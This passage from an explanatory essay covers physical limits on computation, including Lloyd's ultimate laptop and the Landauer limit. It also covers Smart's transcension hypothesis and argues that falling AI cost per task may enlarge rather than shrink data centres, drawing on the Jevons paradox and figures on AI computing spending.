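4 × 9 × 10¹⁶ ÷ (6.63 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second

The memory limit is about 2 × 10³¹ bits, which is the maximum entropy the same energy can have in one litre. By comparison, the chips at Colossus 2 have a combined peak speed of about 3 × 10²¹ eight-bit operations per second.

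Lloyd's result is a bound, not a design. To reach it, all the laptop's matter would have to become radiation at about 590 million K, a state Lloyd compares to a small piece of the Big Bang. A ball with the laptop's volume at that temperature would radiate around 3 × 10²⁶ watts, nearly as much as the Sun, and lose all its energy in less than a billionth of a second unless something contained it. Nobody knows how to contain such a computer, program it or correct its errors.

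By the delay ratio used earlier for brains and planets, the laptop would be as loosely coupled as a planet-sized computer. Each bit could change about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ times a second, or about 10 billion times while light crossed the laptop's one-litre volume.

Ordinary matter has much lower limits. A kilogram of diamond has 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each atom stored one bit and switched once per femtosecond, the diamond would perform 5 × 10⁴⁰ switches per second. Erasing a bit at every switch would release more than 10²⁰ watts at room temperature, so nearly all of its computing would have to be reversible.

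The Landauer limit gives a more useful figure for a computer that erases bits in the ordinary way. With the brain's 20 watts:

20 watts ÷ (2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits erased per second

At 8 to 24 erased bits per operation, that is 3 × 10²⁰ to 9 × 10²⁰ operations per second, or between a tenth and a third of Colossus 2's peak. Real hardware would have to operate well above the limit to work reliably, and Cannell's estimates would reduce the figure by a factor of at least 55. Even so, computers could still be made much smaller.

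None of these limits is a reason to keep a computer to one kilogram. The maximum computing speed Lloyd calculates is proportional to energy, so two such laptops could perform twice as many operations per second as one.

### Smart's transcension hypothesis

The futurist John Smart argues that advanced intelligence will stay small because it keeps moving into denser matter. In his transcension hypothesis, published in 2012, civilisations turn away from outer space towards "inner space", meaning ever smaller, faster and more efficient structures. The process ends in something like a black hole. Smart offers this to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations.

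The hypothesis extrapolates from a long trend in which, Smart argues, each new kind of complex system has processed more energy and information in less space and time. The Sun produces about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, while a brain uses about 14. Processor chips use about 7,000 times as much power per unit of volume as brains. Smart also argues that the trend is a general feature of how the universe develops.

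The astronomer Michael Hart raised a general objection to explanations of this kind in 1975, long before Smart's paper. If other civilisations stay at home because they prefer to, every one of them must keep that preference for its whole history. A single group that preferred to spread could fill much of a galaxy. Smart answers that transcension is a law of development, as predictable as an embryo's growth, rather than a choice. But that claim needs evidence, and the one technological civilisation we know of can't provide much.

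Lloyd's limits also weaken the case for black holes. Squeezing the one-kilogram laptop into a black hole would not increase its maximum number of operations, because its energy would stay the same. Its memory would shrink from 2 × 10³¹ bits to about 4 × 10¹⁶. A signal could cross it in about the time a bit takes to change, so it would no longer be loosely coupled, but according to standard theory it would evaporate in less than 10⁻¹⁶ seconds. Heavier black holes last far longer, but nobody knows how to compute with one or read out an answer. Saving energy favours a cold, spread-out machine, which can erase more bits per joule.

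The trend towards density applies mainly to individual components. Transistors have shrunk for decades, while the largest computers have grown from filling rooms to filling campuses. Keeping delays short is a good reason to pack closely connected parts together, but it doesn't limit how many such clusters a civilisation builds.

### Does a cheaper task mean a smaller system?

The link between efficiency and size depends on how much people use the system:

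total power = number of tasks × energy per task

If the energy per task halves and the number of tasks triples, total energy use rises by half. This effect is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who wrote in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

The table compares recent rates of change over largely overlapping periods. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measures the fall in cost since 2023, and the site figures start in mid-2024. The spending figures come from Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

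| Measure | Change in one year | Change in two years at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a given test score | 13 times lower | 169 times lower |
| Energy per correct answer from small models | 4.2 times lower | 18 times lower |
| IT power at the largest site | 2.3 times higher | 5.3 times higher |
| Computing capacity at the largest site | 3.3 times higher | 11 times higher |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3 times higher | 9 times higher |
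| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4 times higher | 16 times higher |

So far, the cost of each task has fallen rapidly while the largest sites have grown rapidly. If a site's efficiency improved as fast as that of the small models, 2.3 times as much power would let it produce nearly ten times as many answers of the same quality each year. But companies have not kept the quality the same. *The Price of Progress* finds that much of the improvement in test scores came from models that cost more to run, and new models also need larger training runs.

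These rates do not prove that falling costs caused the growth. Companies might have built large sites anyway, because they expected bigger models to be more valuable. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* explains that lower prices could add to this demand, because much useful work, such as reading every scientific paper on a topic, requires running a good enough model thousands of times and is worth doing only when each use is cheap.

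Demand could also level off. Hegghammer thinks the best models are now more capable than most people need for everyday tasks, and mostly uses one that costs $0.26 per task instead of $7.63. If most users did the same and asked for no more work than before, spending would fall by a factor of nearly 30. Demand is more likely to level off for chat, where people have limited time to read the answers, than for agents that work without supervision. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion for the number of AI agents that could soon exist if they run on cheap models.

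Even small models may stay in large buildings. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token, and a data centre can use each read to serve many users at once. A home computer usually serves one person and is idle for most of the day. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that data-centre chips were at least 1.4 times as efficient as local ones running the same model, even when each handled one question at a time. Hegghammer compares home AI to rooftop solar panels, which cost more per unit of electricity than a large solar farm does.

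Privacy, reliability and the need to work without an internet connection favour local machines, though a mixture of local and cloud computing may be cheapest. In a simulation by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, sending easy questions to local models and hard ones to the cloud cut energy use, computing and cost by 60 to 80 per cent compared with using the cloud for everything. If this approach were widely used, data centres would have spare capacity, which their owners could leave idle or use for harder work.
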